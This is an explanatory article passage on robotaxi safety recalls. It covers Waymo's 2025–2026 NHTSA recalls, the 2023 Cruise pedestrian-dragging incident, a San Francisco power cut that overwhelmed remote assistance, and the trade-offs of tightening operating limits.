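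A human driver would normally remember the officer's last instruction. The car may have lacked a rule for what to do once the officer was out of view, or it may have lost track of the officer too quickly. Blocking a simulated officer from view is not difficult, so the tests may have missed the problem because they did not include that case rather than because the simulator was inaccurate. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, and the reports do not mention any later failures. This is weak evidence that the fix works, because Waymo filed the recall less than two weeks after the update.

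News reports disagree about how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. The June and July filings give 3,871 for the earlier construction-zone recall, so someone probably carried that figure over by mistake. The June recall also covered fewer vehicle types.

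| Recall | Date filed | Vehicles | Systems covered | Remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation | Software already updated |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation | Tighter operating limits |
| Freeway construction | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, if able to drive on freeways without a driver | Software still being installed |
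| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation | Freeway driving stopped, software fix unfinished |
| People directing traffic | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation | Software already updated |

The same car can appear in several recalls, so adding up the rows would count it more than once. Each total includes every vehicle with the affected system, whether or not it misbehaved. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault.

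### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

A manoeuvre meant to make a situation safer can itself cause serious harm. The best-known example involved Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

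Pulling over after a minor crash is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. Here, the system mistook the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, so a perception error triggered an unsafe fallback. The rule for pulling over was also flawed, because it let the car move after hitting someone before the system had located that person.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was 5 to 39 percent, so a clean record before the crash would have been weak evidence that the fallback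 was safe.

Testers would have needed to create the situation deliberately, with a person under the car and sensors that could barely detect them. Cruise's recall does not establish whether its simulator ever included such a case. The test would have been useful only if the simulated sensors lost track of the person as the real ones did.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, before the recall. The suspension covered both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The DMV also accused the company of withholding information about the dragging, so the suspension concerned Cruise's disclosure as well as its software.

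### When too many cars ask for help

Stopping can also cause trouble if many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge in requests delayed the answers, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting in the road. The company suspended its service in the city during the outage.

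Suppose 500 cars share ten remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute to answer. The workers can answer 600 requests an hour. If each car sends one request every two hours, they receive 250 an hour, and few cars have to wait. Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request every ten minutes of driving. Keeping all the cars moving would require about 3,000 answers an hour. At 600 an hour, only about 100 cars can be driving at any moment. The other 400 would be standing still, each waiting about 40 minutes for an answer.

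Each car in this example behaves cautiously, and tests of one car at a time would find nothing wrong. The danger arises when many cars need the same limited fallback at once. A simulator could reveal it only by including the fleet, the remote workers and the power cut together. Waymo's explanation suggests the fallback was the main cause, since the cars had a rule for dark signals and handled thousands of them. It does not show whether the company had simulated an outage that large.

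Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. This should reduce the delays but also removes some human checks. Those checks can be wrong, as the Austin school-bus incident showed three weeks later. To decide how often a car should request help, a company has to compare the errors that people catch with the errors they introduce and the delays they cause.

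### Tightening operating limits as a remedy

Tighter operating limits can work before anyone knows the cause of a failure, which is a large advantage over a software fix. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault lies in its cameras, its rules or the simulator that trained it. The limits also take effect quickly. Waymo changed them on the day of the April flood event, while its June freeway software fix reached every car about six weeks after the Bay Area incidents.

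A simple limit is easier to enforce than one that depends on changing conditions. The car's map shows which roads are freeways, but it can't always show which roads will flood in the next hour. Limits can also move the risk elsewhere. Taxis that avoid freeways take longer routes on surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. An assessment of the freeway ban should count any extra harm on those streets as well as the construction-zone entries the ban prevents.

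Deciding when to lift a limit is harder. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November. If these entries were independent and the rate stayed the same, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of two weeks without one. But if the eight entries came from three construction sites, with several cars making the same mistake at each, equally strong evidence that the rate had fallen would require about 37 days without an entry. Both figures assume that the cars drive as many freeway miles as before and meet as much construction.

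Waymo's driverless cars can't collect that evidence while they are off the freeways. Tangri and Calliess's release test similarly can't collect evidence about actions that the baseline never tries. Simulation and closed tracks can provide some evidence in the meantime. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the California restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, so the company may still be able to test on freeways with a person behind the wheel. These tests could show whether the new software recognises real cones and keeps out of closed lanes, with someone ready to brake if it doesn't.
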